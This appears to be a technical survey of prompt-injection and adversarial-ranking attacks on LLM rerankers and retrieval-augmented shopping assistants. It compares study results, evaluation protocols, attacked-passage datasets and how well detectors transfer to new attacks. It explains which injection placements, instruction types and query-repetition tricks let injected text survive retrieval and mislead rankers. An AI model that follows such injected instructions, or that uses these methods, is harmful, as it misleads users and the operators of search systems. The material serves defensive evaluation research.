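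The average nDCG@10 fell from 0.6584 to 0.2947, a drop of 55 percent. Without the three models whose scores hardly changed, it fell from 0.69 to 0.23, or 66 percent. The other 12 models had 48 attacked runs, and in 47 of them the reranked list scored lower than the BM25 list it started from (0.51), so skipping the reranker would have given better results.

Qian and colleagues had earlier found larger losses with the same kind of test. On the 2019 queries, Llama-3-8B fell from 0.69 to 0.11 and Llama-3-70B from 0.74 to 0.07. On the 2020 queries, the 70B model fell to 0.02. Qian and colleagues did not specify which injection or ranking paradigm they used, so Yin and colleagues could make only a loose comparison. In Yin and colleagues' closest result, Llama-3-8B fell from 0.66 to 0.16 with task replacement at the end.

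Yin and colleagues also measured success rates on sets of four, so the two measurements can be compared for the same model, injection and placement. All figures below are for the 2019 queries.

| Model | Injection and placement | Success in sets of four | Clean nDCG@10 | Attacked nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Task replacement, end | 99.8% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | Redefinition, start | 99.3% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
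| Qwen3-32B | Task replacement, end | 90.0% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | Task replacement, start | 85.8% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Task replacement, end | 56.0% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Task replacement, start | 27.0% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Task replacement, end | 8.2% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Task replacement, end | 6.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The success rate on small sets indicates damage to the ranking fairly well when it is very high or very low, but poorly in between. For Qwen3-32B, moving the task-replacement text from the end of the passage to the start lowered the success rate by only four points, but the ranking kept more than twice as much of its quality. Redefinition at the start had the highest success rate of the three Qwen3-32B tests but damaged the ranking less than task replacement at the end.

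The mismatch for Gemma-3-4B is more worrying, because the attack's success rate was only 27 percent but the ranking lost almost a third of its score. One likely reason is that each small set contained a single attacked passage, while a good answer in the full ranking may compete with three in one set and more further up the tree. If each of three attacked passages had an independent 27 percent chance of beating the good answer, it would stay ahead of all three only 39 percent of the time ($0.73^3$). A success rate measured with one attacked passage per set can therefore understate the damage done by many attacked passages, even though it can also overstate the damage done by one.

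For 14 of the 15 models, injections at the end of the passage did more harm on average than injections at the start. Yin and colleagues report a mean gap of 0.1106, which matches the average over those 14 models. Including the exception, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lowers the average to 0.10. The gap is about twice as large for task replacement (0.13) as for redefinition (0.07). A study that tested only one placement could therefore misestimate the loss substantially, and the error would be very large for some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.16 with task replacement at the end and 0.52 with it at the start.

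### Two ways to lose nothing

Gemma-3-1B and the two Flan-T5 models lost almost nothing under attack, but for different reasons. Gemma-3-1B often failed to produce valid output, and its clean score of 0.23 was less than half that of BM25. An attack can hardly worsen a ranking that is already this bad, so Gemma-3-1B's loss of zero is no evidence of robustness.

The Flan-T5 models are an exception. In these older Google models, one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the answer. Their clean scores were 0.66 and 0.69, similar to those of several models that collapsed, and their success rates on small sets were also low. Yin and colleagues suggest that the architecture protects them. That is plausible, but the Flan-T5 models were also trained differently from the others, and two models from one family aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

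Both Flan-T5 models did slightly better under some attacks. The smaller model's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with task replacement at the start, and the larger model's rose from 0.69 to 0.71 with redefinition at the start. Both gains were statistically significant. The test design may explain them, because only irrelevant passages carried the added text. A model that ignores the instruction but treats the text as off-topic will rank those passages lower, which improves its score.

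### Higher success, smaller loss

The same mismatch appears between datasets. Yin and colleagues repeated their tests on DBpedia, a collection for finding entities such as people and places, whose texts average about 50 words. Success rates were higher there than on any of their other datasets, perhaps because an injection makes up more of a short text, but nDCG@10 fell much less than on TREC 2019.

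They attribute this to stronger rankers losing more under attack. More simply, the DBpedia scores were probably lower before the attack, so they had less room to fall. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, setwise heapsort with three Flan-T5 models scored 0.40 to 0.43 on DBpedia without any attack, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 on TREC 2019. If the other models show a similar gap, even an attack that destroyed the DBpedia ranking would lower its score by only about 0.4.

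Dividing the loss by the clean score makes such comparisons fairer:

$$\text{Relative loss}=\frac{\text{nDCG}_{\text{clean}}-\text{nDCG}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{nDCG}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an attack lowers one ranking's score from 0.42 to 0.12 and another's from 0.70 to 0.20. The absolute losses are 0.30 and 0.50, but the relative loss is 71 percent for both. Relative loss becomes unstable when the clean score is close to zero, so it is best to report both the clean and attacked scores, from which readers can calculate either loss.

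### A high success rate with little damage

Attacking every non-relevant passage doesn't always do much damage to the ranking. When Parry and colleagues did this with their prompt-word injections, the losses were small. The table gives results for the 2019 queries as worst case (attacks on non-relevant passages only) / no attack / best case (attacks on relevant passages only). Precision@10 is the share of the top ten passages that are relevant, and TAS-B is a ranker that encodes the query and the passage separately and compares the two encodings.

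| Ranker | nDCG@10 | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Electra | 0.69 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.83 |
| TAS-B | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.82 |
| ColBERT | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.77 / 0.82 |

With monoT5, a single prompt word had raised 78 percent of passages, but adding the best injection to every non-relevant passage lowered nDCG@10 by only 0.03. Most of those passages started far down the list and stayed out of the top ten. On the 2020 queries, nDCG@10 fell by 0.04.

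These limits apply only to the injections that Parry and colleagues tried, and a stronger attack would widen them. They are also oracle figures, which assume the attacker knows which of the many injections works best on each passage, as no real attacker would. Even with that advantage, the attacks did far less harm than the instruction injections did to most of the models Yin and colleagues tested. The two studies differ in attack, ranker and number of candidates, so the difference in harm can't be attributed to any one of these.

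A loss of 0.03 can still matter to someone choosing between rankers, because good rankers differ by about that much. Parry and colleagues say that the order of the systems changes between the scenarios, and the precision scores support this. By precision, monoT5 is second without attacks, first when only relevant passages are attacked, and behind TAS-B when only non-relevant ones are. The example they give for nDCG@10 doesn't show a change, since monoT5 is still ahead of TAS-B in the best case (0.73 to 0.72).

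### Could anyone carry out this attack?

An attacker would need to know the assessors' grades to target every grade-0 passage, and would need to be able to edit all those passages, which usually belong to many different owners. Yin and colleagues concede that these are "conditions that are often unlikely to occur in practice".

The design still has some merit. The owners could all use the trick without conspiring if it became common, as keyword stuffing once did. An operator may also reasonably want to know how badly the ranking could be damaged.

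The test injects text only into irrelevant passages, although owners of good pages would also use the trick if it became common. The injected text therefore marks which passages are irrelevant. A model that always follows the injections ranks those passages first, and its score falls to zero if there are at least ten of them. If the researchers had injected only the grade-3 passages, the same model would probably have scored higher than in its clean run. The choice of targets thus determines whether the attack appears to damage or improve the ranking, even though the model's weakness is the same.

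A more realistic test would choose which passages to attack without looking at their relevance grades. Researchers could attack a random 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent of the candidates and plot nDCG@10 against the percentage attacked. This would show whether a few attacked passages can ruin a ranking or it takes most of the list, which can't be determined from the small sets or the all-or-nothing tests.

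### One attacker at a time

The furniture shop controls one page, so a test of what it could achieve alters only that page and reranks all 100 candidates. Besides the page's new rank, the researcher can record the change in nDCG@10, which measures how much the page's rise worsens the results for the reader. Even a perfect attack on one page has a limited effect on the ranking. In the example with grades 3, 2 and 1, it lowers nDCG@10 by at most 0.30.

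*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) uses this design for systems in which a chatbot answers from retrieved documents. The reranker receives ten documents and passes on five. The researchers attack either the document that the clean reranker placed sixth, just below the cutoff, or the one it placed tenth. With 200 queries, two positions and two retrieval systems, each of the seven attacks has 800 targets. They report the change in nDCG@5 and the attacked document's average rank, along with measures of how far that document gets through the system.

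This rule chooses a target without using grades, which is closer to what an attacker could do. Some targets may therefore be relevant, and promoting a relevant target can raise nDCG@5. The average change could then be near zero even though many individual rankings got worse, so it helps to report results by the target's grade wherever one exists.

The number of attackers may also change which model looks safer. In Qian and colleagues' full-ranking test, Llama-3-70B lost more than Llama-3-8B. In their small web test, with one attacked page out of ten, the 70B model held up better. This is weak evidence that the two designs measure different weaknesses.

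One reason for attacking everything at once is probably that it takes fewer model calls. With about 125 calls per ranking, a single attacked run over the 43 queries from 2019 takes some 5,400 calls. Testing ten targets per query separately takes about 54,000 for one model, one injection and one placement. Heapsort also causes a problem if it stops after ten places, as in the work by Zhuang and colleagues. The passages below tenth place then have no complete order from the model, so the test can show that D entered the top ten but not that it rose from 90th place to 40th.

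### Passages that nobody graded

Because standard scoring counts ungraded candidates as grade 0, it can exaggerate the harm from an attack.

Suppose an attack lifts an ungraded passage above the passages with grades 3, 2 and 1. nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.70. If the ungraded passage answers the query and an assessor would have given it a 2, the top four grades would be 2, 3, 2, 1 and the ideal order would be 3, 2, 2, 1. nDCG@10 would then be 0.94, so most of the recorded damage would come from the missing grade.

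Missing grades also affect which passages are attacked. Yin and colleagues describe their targets as documents with a relevance label of 0. These could be only the passages that an assessor graded 0, or they could also include ungraded passages, if the code fills in a 0 for them. Including ungraded passages means attacking more passages, some of which may be good answers, while excluding them leaves them unmodified to compete with the attacked ones. The same ranker can therefore show different losses under the two readings.

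Missing grades could easily account for a change of 0.03, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.73 to 0.07, because the score would drop that far only if most of the graded answers had left the top ten. Researchers can check this by counting the ungraded passages in the top ten before and after the attack. If the attack brings in more of them, assessors can grade those few passages, with the injected text removed, before anyone treats the whole loss as damage.

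## What changes when the attacked passage must first be retrieved?

Yin and colleagues retrieved their hundred candidates with BM25 before they altered any text, so the reranker still received every attacked passage. The furniture shop can't rely on this, because the first stage scores page D again when the search engine indexes the new version. If D drops out of the candidate list, the reranker never receives it.

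### How an edit can hide a passage

An instruction to the ranker usually contains few of the words that people search for, so BM25 lowers the passage's score for the added length. Suppose D has 60 words, the average for the collection, and uses "concrete" twice. With the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, the word contributes the following, before BM25 weights it by rarity:

$$\frac{2\times 2.2}{2+1.2}=1.38$$

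If the shop adds a 60-word instruction that contains no query words, the page doubles in length and the contribution falls by 22 percent:

$$\frac{2\times 2.2}{2+2.1}=1.07$$

If the 60 new words had included "concrete" twice, the contribution would have been 1.44, slightly more than before the edit. Repeating the query can therefore make up for the added length.

Dense retrieval, the main alternative to BM25, turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. One vector represents the whole passage, so adding text shifts it even when the original sentences stay in place. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026; not the Qian of *The Ranking Blind Spot*) took the top-ranked passage for each of 3,452 questions, brought it to a standard length, and had a language model add one sentence that made a false claim but matched the passage's topic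 and style. Only 38.2 percent of the altered passages reached the top ten, though some of the loss may come from the change in length. When Qian first tuned the passage's wording against the retriever, 84.6 percent reached the top ten.

How often an injected instruction fails to be retrieved depends on the text around it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, criticize tests that assume the attack will be retrieved, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email carries the attack. They added injected instructions to 11 search collections, one per query, with no relevant text around them, which is the hardest case for an attacker. None reached the top five results. With a short opening tuned to the query, nearly all reached the top five on most collections.

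A relevant page with an instruction at the end is much more likely to be retrieved than an instruction alone. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, added instructions to the end of copied relevant abstracts and tested them on 300 queries about scientific claims. With BM25, 76.3 percent of these pages reached the top ten, compared with 100 percent of pages that had query words stuffed into the title and opening sentence. A furniture page with an instruction at the end would probably do worse than the copied abstracts because it was a weaker match for the query.

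### Following a product through the whole system

*Can It Reach the Generator?* measures these losses in a shopping assistant. It attacks the products that a clean reranker placed sixth and tenth of ten. The reranker passes its top five to a generator (the model that writes the answer), which recommends three of them. Qwen3-8B is both the listwise reranker and the generator.

The queries come from Amazon's ESCI data, in which people labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. The researchers kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products. They used a sample of 200 queries for BM25 and another 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 queries in both samples. For targets in tenth place, they chose queries so that each of the four labels accounted for 50 of the 200 targets.

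They compare two protocols:

- **Frozen context.** The altered product takes a fixed place in the old candidate list, and only the later stages run again.
- **End to end.** The altered product replaces the original in the collection, the system indexes it again, and every stage runs from the start.

Earlier studies of product recommendation mostly used a frozen context with a single model. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, for instance, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a fixed set of products in random order, with no retrieval stage. They recorded the target's average rank, which they expected to be 5.5 without an attack.

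Three indicators measure how far the altered product gets through the system. *Retrieval survival* is the share of targets that stay in the retriever's top ten. *Reranking exposure* is the share that reach the reranker's top five, and so the generator. *Generation success* is the share that the generator recommends. A product must pass each stage to reach the next. Without an attack, generation success is zero because the products that the clean reranker places sixth and tenth never reach the generator.

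The seven attacks fall into three families:

- **Instruction override (IOA)** adds the redefinition injection from Qian and colleagues to the end of the product text.
- **Attacks written by language models** comprise CORE-review, which resembles a customer review, CORE-reason, which resembles a buying guide, and TAP, which revises its text repeatedly in response to the target system's output.
- **Gradient-based attacks** (SRP, RAF and STS) use the model's weights to choose about 30 tokens that make the model more likely to name the product first.

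The table gives the results for targets in tenth place as percentages, with BM25 first and dense retrieval second. Retrieval survival is 100 percent by construction in the frozen context, so the table shows only the end-to-end figure.

| Attack | Retrieval survival | Exposure, frozen | Exposure, end to end | Generation success, frozen | Generation success, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA | 50.5 / 68.0 | 65.0 / 73.5 | 15.5 / 25.5 | 41.0 / 46.0 | 12.0 / 17.5 |
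| CORE-review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 61.0 / 61.5 | 51.5 / 58.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 / 98.5 | 60.0 / 65.0 | 62.5 / 72.5 | 44.5 / 54.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 59.5 / 60.5 | 40.5 / 45.5 | 57.0 / 56.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 |
| SRP | 74.0 / 79.5 | 4.0 / 8.0 | 3.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| RAF | 78.0 / 75.5 | 3.5 / 6.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| STS | 66.5 / 76.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 |

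On average, 79.9 percent of the altered products survived retrieval. IOA's products were dropped most often, because it adds the same text to every product whatever the shopper asked for. The two CORE attacks still got the product recommended in 46.5 to 59.0 percent of cases. TAP's products survived BM25 retrieval about as often as CORE-review's, but the reranker more often left TAP's outside the top five.

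The gradient-based attacks ended near or below 2 percent. They did no better than 2.5 percent even in the frozen context, where nothing could drop out at retrieval, so they were already failing at the reranker. The researchers instead describe the result as a collapse before the generator. RAF's original results were also modest. With Llama-3.1-8B, Xing and colleagues report average ranks of 3.3 to 4.4, depending on the type of product, compared with the expected 5.5. A gain of one or two places would rarely move a product from tenth place into the top five.

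CORE-reason is the only attack that did better end to end with both retrievers. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, so retrieval tends to favour the altered product. For targets in tenth place, generation success rose by only 3.5 points with BM25 and 4.5 with dense retrieval (7 and 9 targets out of 200), which could be chance. The evidence is stronger for targets in sixth place, where success rose by 6.5 points with BM25 and by 20.5 with dense retrieval.

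### Splitting the success rate

If an attack can succeed only when search finds the altered text, its overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds a false document to a chatbot's sources, and the attack succeeds if the chatbot repeats the false answer. Several 2026 studies report both how often search finds the document and how often the attack succeeds once it is found. In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 MS MARCO questions to test documents that imitate a model's step-by-step reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B as the chatbot, search found 91 percent of the documents, and 79.1 percent of those succeeded, for an overall success rate of 72 percent (0.91 × 0.791).

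Counting retrieval failures can reverse the order of two attacks. Before any refinement, the same kind of document succeeded in 71.6 percent of the cases in which search found it, compared with 68.4 percent for a document with an injected instruction. But search found only 74 percent of the unrefined documents and 95 percent of those with an injected instruction, so the overall success rates were 53 and 65 percent. A frozen test would probably have ranked the weaker attack higher.

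A document can also be easy to find but unconvincing. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a plain statement of the false answer with a longer text that presented it as a correction to the record. On 100 questions from the Natural Questions collection, search always found the plain statement, but the attack succeeded only 55 percent of the time. Search found the longer text in 97 percent of cases, and the attack succeeded in 84.5 percent of those, or 82 percent overall.

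Even if search retrieves every attacked page, all the attacks may still fail. Zhou and colleagues selected 104 cases in which the attacked page had reached the top five, then gave the retrieved pages to two small language models. They confirmed no case in which a model carried out the injected task, though four cases remained unresolved for each combination of model and prompt. They chose the final success criterion after seeing preliminary labels, so the result is only suggestive.

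The formula fails if an attack can appear to succeed without the altered text. In *SilentRetrieval*, a judge model classified the chatbot as endorsing the attacker's answer for 21.3 percent of questions even when the planted passage contained no false claim. Qian reports the share of passages found and the overall success rate separately. Dividing the success rate by the share found would not give the true success rate for retrieved passages, because some of the successes had another cause.

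The product recommendation study doesn't have this problem, since its clean success rate is zero. For IOA with BM25, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Targets | Found by search | In the top five | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen context | 200 | 200 | 130 | 82 |
| End to end | 200 | 101 | 31 | 24 |

Losing half the targets at retrieval explains only part of the drop. Of the 101 targets that were retrieved, 31 reached the top five after reranking, but about 66 would have if they had done as well at the reranker as the frozen targets did.

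One likely reason is the targets' position in the reranker's input. The frozen protocol put every target in the last of ten places, while re-indexing can move those that are still retrieved elsewhere. In a separate check, the researchers moved the same IOA targets from last place to sixth and left the other eight products where they were. The share of targets that the reranker put in its top three fell from 66.2 to 31.2 percent. Part of IOA's apparent end-to-end failure may therefore come from losing the favourable position that the frozen protocol gave its targets.

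CORE-reason also did better in last place than in sixth, which seems to conflict with its gain when retrieval moved it up the list. Both results make sense if the reranker gives more weight to the start and end of its input than to the middle, as language models often do with long inputs. The check covered only two positions, too few to confirm this.

### Do frozen tests overstate the danger?

*Can It Reach the Generator?* concludes that earlier protocols substantially overstate how well these attacks work. Its results for targets in tenth place partly support this, since average generation success fell from 30.0 percent in the frozen context to 22.7 percent end to end. For targets in sixth place, however, the average stayed at about 33 percent because losses for IOA offset gains for the two CORE attacks.

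The frozen figures above also include a reranker, which most of the earlier studies left out. The closest match to those studies is a test in which the generator read all ten products directly. For the tenth-place targets, averaged over the two retrievers, the results were:

| Attack | Generator alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 77.5% | 40.3% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 46.8% |
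| IOA | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Average of all seven attacks | 21.9% | 22.7% |

On these figures, testing the generator alone greatly overstates TAP's success and understates that of the other three. The reranker can help an attacker because it moves the altered product up the list, and the generator tends to favour products that appear early in its input. In a frozen context, adding a reranker raised generation success by 16.5 points on average, but passing on only five products instead of ten lowered it by 4.6 points.

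The direction of the error depends on the attack. Earlier studies reported success rates of around 80 percent for the strongest attacks, but they used different models and data, so this experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the missing stages.

### When each protocol is useful

Keeping the retrieved pages fixed makes it easier to identify what caused a change in the model's output. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, studied assistants that read live web pages and recommend businesses such as hotels. They saved the pages that two Claude models had retrieved, edited one page, and gave the set back to the model in the same order. Searching again after each edit might also have changed the other pages or their order, which would have made the effect of the edit hard to isolate.

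In Caville and colleagues' experiment, the target came first in 62 of 124 trials, each allowing up to 20 edits. The model's output can vary even when the context is fixed, so they repeated the successful edits in new sessions, where the edits worked 80.5 percent of the time on average. They state that they did not test whether a live search would still retrieve an edited page.

The frozen test is the better choice for someone studying a reranker. A reranker that follows an instruction in a passage has a weakness even if the current search engine filters that passage out, and the operator may later replace the search engine. The frozen test also takes less work because it doesn't require re-indexing the collection for each altered passage.

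The end-to-end test better estimates how often the furniture shop would succeed on a particular system, but its result is specific to that system. When Qian enlarged a collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of attacked passages in the top ten fell from 86.4 to 74.2 percent. Chang and colleagues found no clear link between collection size and attack success across their 11 collections, but their attack failed more often when many ordinary passages closely matched the query.

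The number of candidates matters too. The shopping assistant reranks only ten products, so a product that slips from eighth to fifteenth place is lost. It would still be on the list in a system that reranks a hundred. The published averages suggest that many of the lost products were near misses. For IOA with BM25, the average final rank was 10.94, and the 50.5 percent that survived can't have ranked better than first. The average rank of the lost products was therefore at most

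$$\frac{10.94-0.505\times 1}{0.495}\approx 21$$

A list of a hundred would have kept most of the products, unless the researchers capped the ranks of those that fell further. IOA's low retrieval survival may be due as much to the short candidate list as to the attack.

The study covers only product search, and it shows the models only titles and short feature lists. Real shops also rank products by ratings and sales, which a seller can't change by editing the description. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as the reranker, the generator and the model against which they tuned the gradient-based attacks, so all the results depend on it. Repeating the study with another model would also change the targets, because they come from the clean ranking.

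## Can one collection of attacked passages be reused on other rankers?

Researchers usually make new attacked passages for each ranker they test. This takes a lot of computing, and different studies rarely test their rankers on the same text. One shortcut is to make the passages once and publish them so that everyone can run their own ranker on the same files.

Reusing one collection of attacked passages on other rankers changes what the test measures. A *fixed collection* measures transfer, meaning whether attacks written for one ranker also work on another. In an *adaptive test*, researchers rerun the attack procedure on every ranker, which measures how well each one resists an attacker who adjusts to it.

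Suppose the furniture shop writes a sentence that lifts page D from rank 60 to rank 5 on one ranker but leaves it at rank 60 on another. With a fixed collection, the second result counts as a failed attack, even though the shop could try fifty other sentences on that ranker and might find one that works. A high success rate on stored passages is therefore good evidence that a ranker has a weakness, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it is robust.

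An attack's success can depend heavily on the helper model used to build it. Brittle-BERT uses a helper model to choose the word fragments it adds. In the EMPRA study by Bigdeli and colleagues, it put 81.3 percent of the Easy-5 passages into the top ten of the MiniLM ranker when the helper imitated MiniLM, but only 43.4 percent when the helper was a general model trained on other data. Yet Brittle-BERT also put 83.6 percent into the top ten of ELECTRA, which the helper did not imitate. Both rankers were trained on MS MARCO, so they probably share many weaknesses.

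### Documents that people altered

The oldest of these collections is ASRC, which Raifer, Raiber and colleagues built from a student competition for *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). According to the collection's official page, *ASRC2017*, 52 students each wrote for three of the 31 queries, with five or six competing on each. Students competing on the same query started from the same relevant document and revised their texts over eight rounds to rank higher. This produced 1,248 documents of up to 150 words, of which 897 are distinct, presumably because students often left a text unchanged.

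Unlike most attack collections, ASRC has relevance labels for the altered text. Annotators judged every version, so a researcher can check whether a document that rose in the ranking also became a better answer. The grades run from 0 to 3 but don't mean the same as TREC's. A document gets a 3 if at least five annotators called it relevant, a 2 if four did and a 1 if three did, so the grade measures agreement more than quality. Five annotators also marked keyword stuffing.

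The students who wrote the text in ASRC were competing for high rankings from LambdaMART, an older ranker built from decision trees. Testing a neural ranker on ASRC therefore uses text that wasn't written to exploit that ranker.

Later competitions partly fix this. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes four new competitions in which students, some using AI tools, wrote for several queries at once and competed against two bots that used GPT-3.5. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reuses data from earlier competitions, including one whose ranker was a BERT model trained on MS MARCO.

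An evaluation can also mix stored and live opponents. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), two students competed on each query against three planted players, each impersonating a student from the 2017 competition. Only the live students could adapt to the new ranker, because the planted players used text written in 2017.

### Passages that attack programs altered

Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built a much larger collection, DARA, in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* to test detectors, which try to recognize attacked passages and remove them before ranking. They used the attacks PRADA, PAT and their own IDEM. For each query and attack, they ranked BM25's top 1,000 candidates with MiniLM and drew one target at random from rank 51 or below. About 95 percent of the targets should therefore start below rank 100, a range that most attack studies skip.

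The dataset includes only attacked passages that rose in MiniLM's ranking. It has 143,897 passages for training, 10,079 for validation and 10,065 for testing. In the test set, this filter removed 402 of 10,467 attempts.

The filter hardly matters for training a detector, but it makes DARA unsuitable for comparing MiniLM with other rankers. MiniLM's attack success rate is 100 percent by construction, so almost any other ranker will look more robust. The filter may also have discarded passages that would have risen in another ranker's results.

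*Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers* (Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger form of the same problem. It provides the data behind CRAFT in two versions. *Gold* has the best attack found for each of 10,000 targets, and *Diamond* has the 5,580 that rose furthest on MiniLM. Diamond's targets are also easier for other attacks. EMPRA put 87.9 percent of Diamond's Easy-5 targets into the top ten, compared with 43.5 percent on CRAFT's test queries, most of which had failed Diamond's filter. Gold is the better choice for testing rankers because it also keeps the weak results.

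Liu and colleagues released BestIR, a collection of existing datasets, with their survey. They list twelve datasets for work on attacks, including ASRC and DARA, but most of the others are ordinary search collections, such as MS MARCO, that contain no attacked text, so two researchers who report results "on BestIR" may have run very different tests.

### CRAFT on other rankers

The most extensive transfer results come from the CRAFT study. Bigdeli and colleagues trained the attack on MiniLM's rankings and then tested it on four other rankers:

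- DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA, which, like MiniLM, are small models trained on MS MARCO that read the query and passage together.
- Qwen3-Embedding, which compares a vector for the query with a vector for the passage.
- RankZephyr, a listwise reranker built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It ranks 20 passages at a time, working up from the bottom of the list in steps of ten.

The table gives results for the better version of CRAFT on the MS MARCO queries, with Easy-5 first and Hard-5 second. All figures except places gained are percentages.

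| Ranker | Any rise | Top 10 | Top 50 | Mean places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 99.4 / 100.0 | 44.5 / 22.2 | 95.8 / 70.5 | 59.7 / 940.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 97.6 / 99.5 | 43.1 / 23.5 | 89.6 / 59.9 | 113.5 / 711.6 |
| ELECTRA | 97.7 / 99.8 | 43.1 / 17.0 | 92.1 / 57.8 | 100.6 / 658.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 98.5 / 100.0 | 27.6 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 31.4 | 129.1 / 658.7 |
| RankZephyr | 88.7 / 99.6 | 19.0 / 5.6 | 62.2 / 25.5 | 37.9 / 742.7 |

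The attack transfers almost fully to DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA, but much less to the two rankers that work differently. RankZephyr is still vulnerable, though. On the TREC 2019 queries, CRAFT put 41.1 percent of the Easy-5 passages and 23.5 percent of the Hard-5 passages into RankZephyr's top ten.

RankZephyr would have looked nearly immune if it had been tested only with PRADA. PRADA raised 59.8 percent of the Easy-5 passages on MiniLM but only 25.4 percent on RankZephyr, where it put 0.3 percent into the top ten and lowered the passages by 1.6 places on average. PRADA swaps in synonyms that happen to suit one ranker, which probably exploits quirks of that ranker, whereas CRAFT adds a sentence on the query's topic, which raises a passage's score on most rankers. How robust a new ranker looks on a fixed collection therefore depends heavily on which attacks the collection contains.

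It also matters which ranker picked the final text. Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained attack model needs no further access to the victim, but their published algorithm still uses a ranker to pick the best of several versions. If MiniLM picked the version, every ranker received the same passages and the figures measure transfer. If each new ranker picked its own, the attack adapted slightly to each one and the figures overstate transfer.

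### The same passages or the same starting ranks?

Easy-5 passages rose nearly twice as far on DistilRoBERTa as on MiniLM, although slightly fewer reached the top ten. As with EMPRA on ELECTRA, the targets came from MiniLM's ranked list, and DistilRoBERTa had initially ranked some of them lower than MiniLM did.

In any comparison between rankers, researchers can either use the same passages, which start at different ranks under each ranker, or take targets from fixed positions in each ranker's own list, which gives the rankers different passages.

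Suppose a study takes 100 target passages from ranks 51 to 100 of ranker X and tests the same passages on ranker Y. Suppose also that both rankers are equally vulnerable, meaning that a target's chance of reaching the top ten depends only on its starting rank.

| Starting rank | Chance of reaching the top 10 | Targets on X | Successes on X | Targets on Y | Successes on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
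| 11–50 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 51–100 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 101–200 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| All | | 100 | 50 | 100 | 41 |

X looks more vulnerable than Y, at 50 percent against 41, only because the study took the targets from X's list. If it had taken them from Y's list, Y would probably have looked worse.

One remedy is to share the targets but choose them without using either ranker's output, for example at random from BM25's candidates. The targets' starting ranks still differ between rankers, but the choice no longer favours one ranker. Sharing also means that both rankers score the same text, which is the only option with a fixed collection.

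Another option is to match the starting ranks. *Can It Reach the Generator?* did this by sampling queries separately for each of its two retrievers, so that every target started at the intended rank. Most of the queries therefore differ between the two retrievers. When the instruction attack IOA survives dense retrieval more often than it survives BM25, part of the difference may come from the products.

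Researchers could instead use the same passages for both rankers and match the starting ranks by keeping only targets that both place in the same range. In the example, that leaves the 50 targets that start between 51 and 100 on both, and each ranker scores 50 percent. But this discards half the data and keeps only passages on which the rankers roughly agree. With five rankers, there might be hardly any passages left.

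The third remedy is to share the targets and report success separately for each range of starting ranks. In the example, attack success is again 50 percent on both rankers between ranks 51 and 100. The rankers can't be compared in the other ranges because X has no targets there, so this remedy works only when the targets come from the whole list and each range has enough of them. For most comparisons, the best choice seems to be drawing targets at random from BM25's candidates and reporting results by starting rank. This keeps the text identical across rankers and shows where the starting ranks differ.

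### Training and testing on the same attacks

Publishing attacked passages also lets people train defences on them, but a defence can learn patterns specific to one attack rather than anything general about manipulation. Chen and colleagues tested this with DARA by training a detector on one attack and trying it on the others. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa detector given only the passage. The test has equal numbers of original and attacked passages, so guessing would give 50 percent.

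| Trained on | Tested on PRADA | Tested on PAT | Tested on IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The detector is close to useless against an attack it hasn't seen, as every row but the last shows. Reporting only the last row would make detection look almost solved.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, a guard model trained on a small set of attacks detected attacks with an F1 score of 97.3 percent (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct). A guard could memorize IOA's fixed text from a few examples. Training the guard on some attack families and testing it on the rest would show how much it had learned beyond that text.

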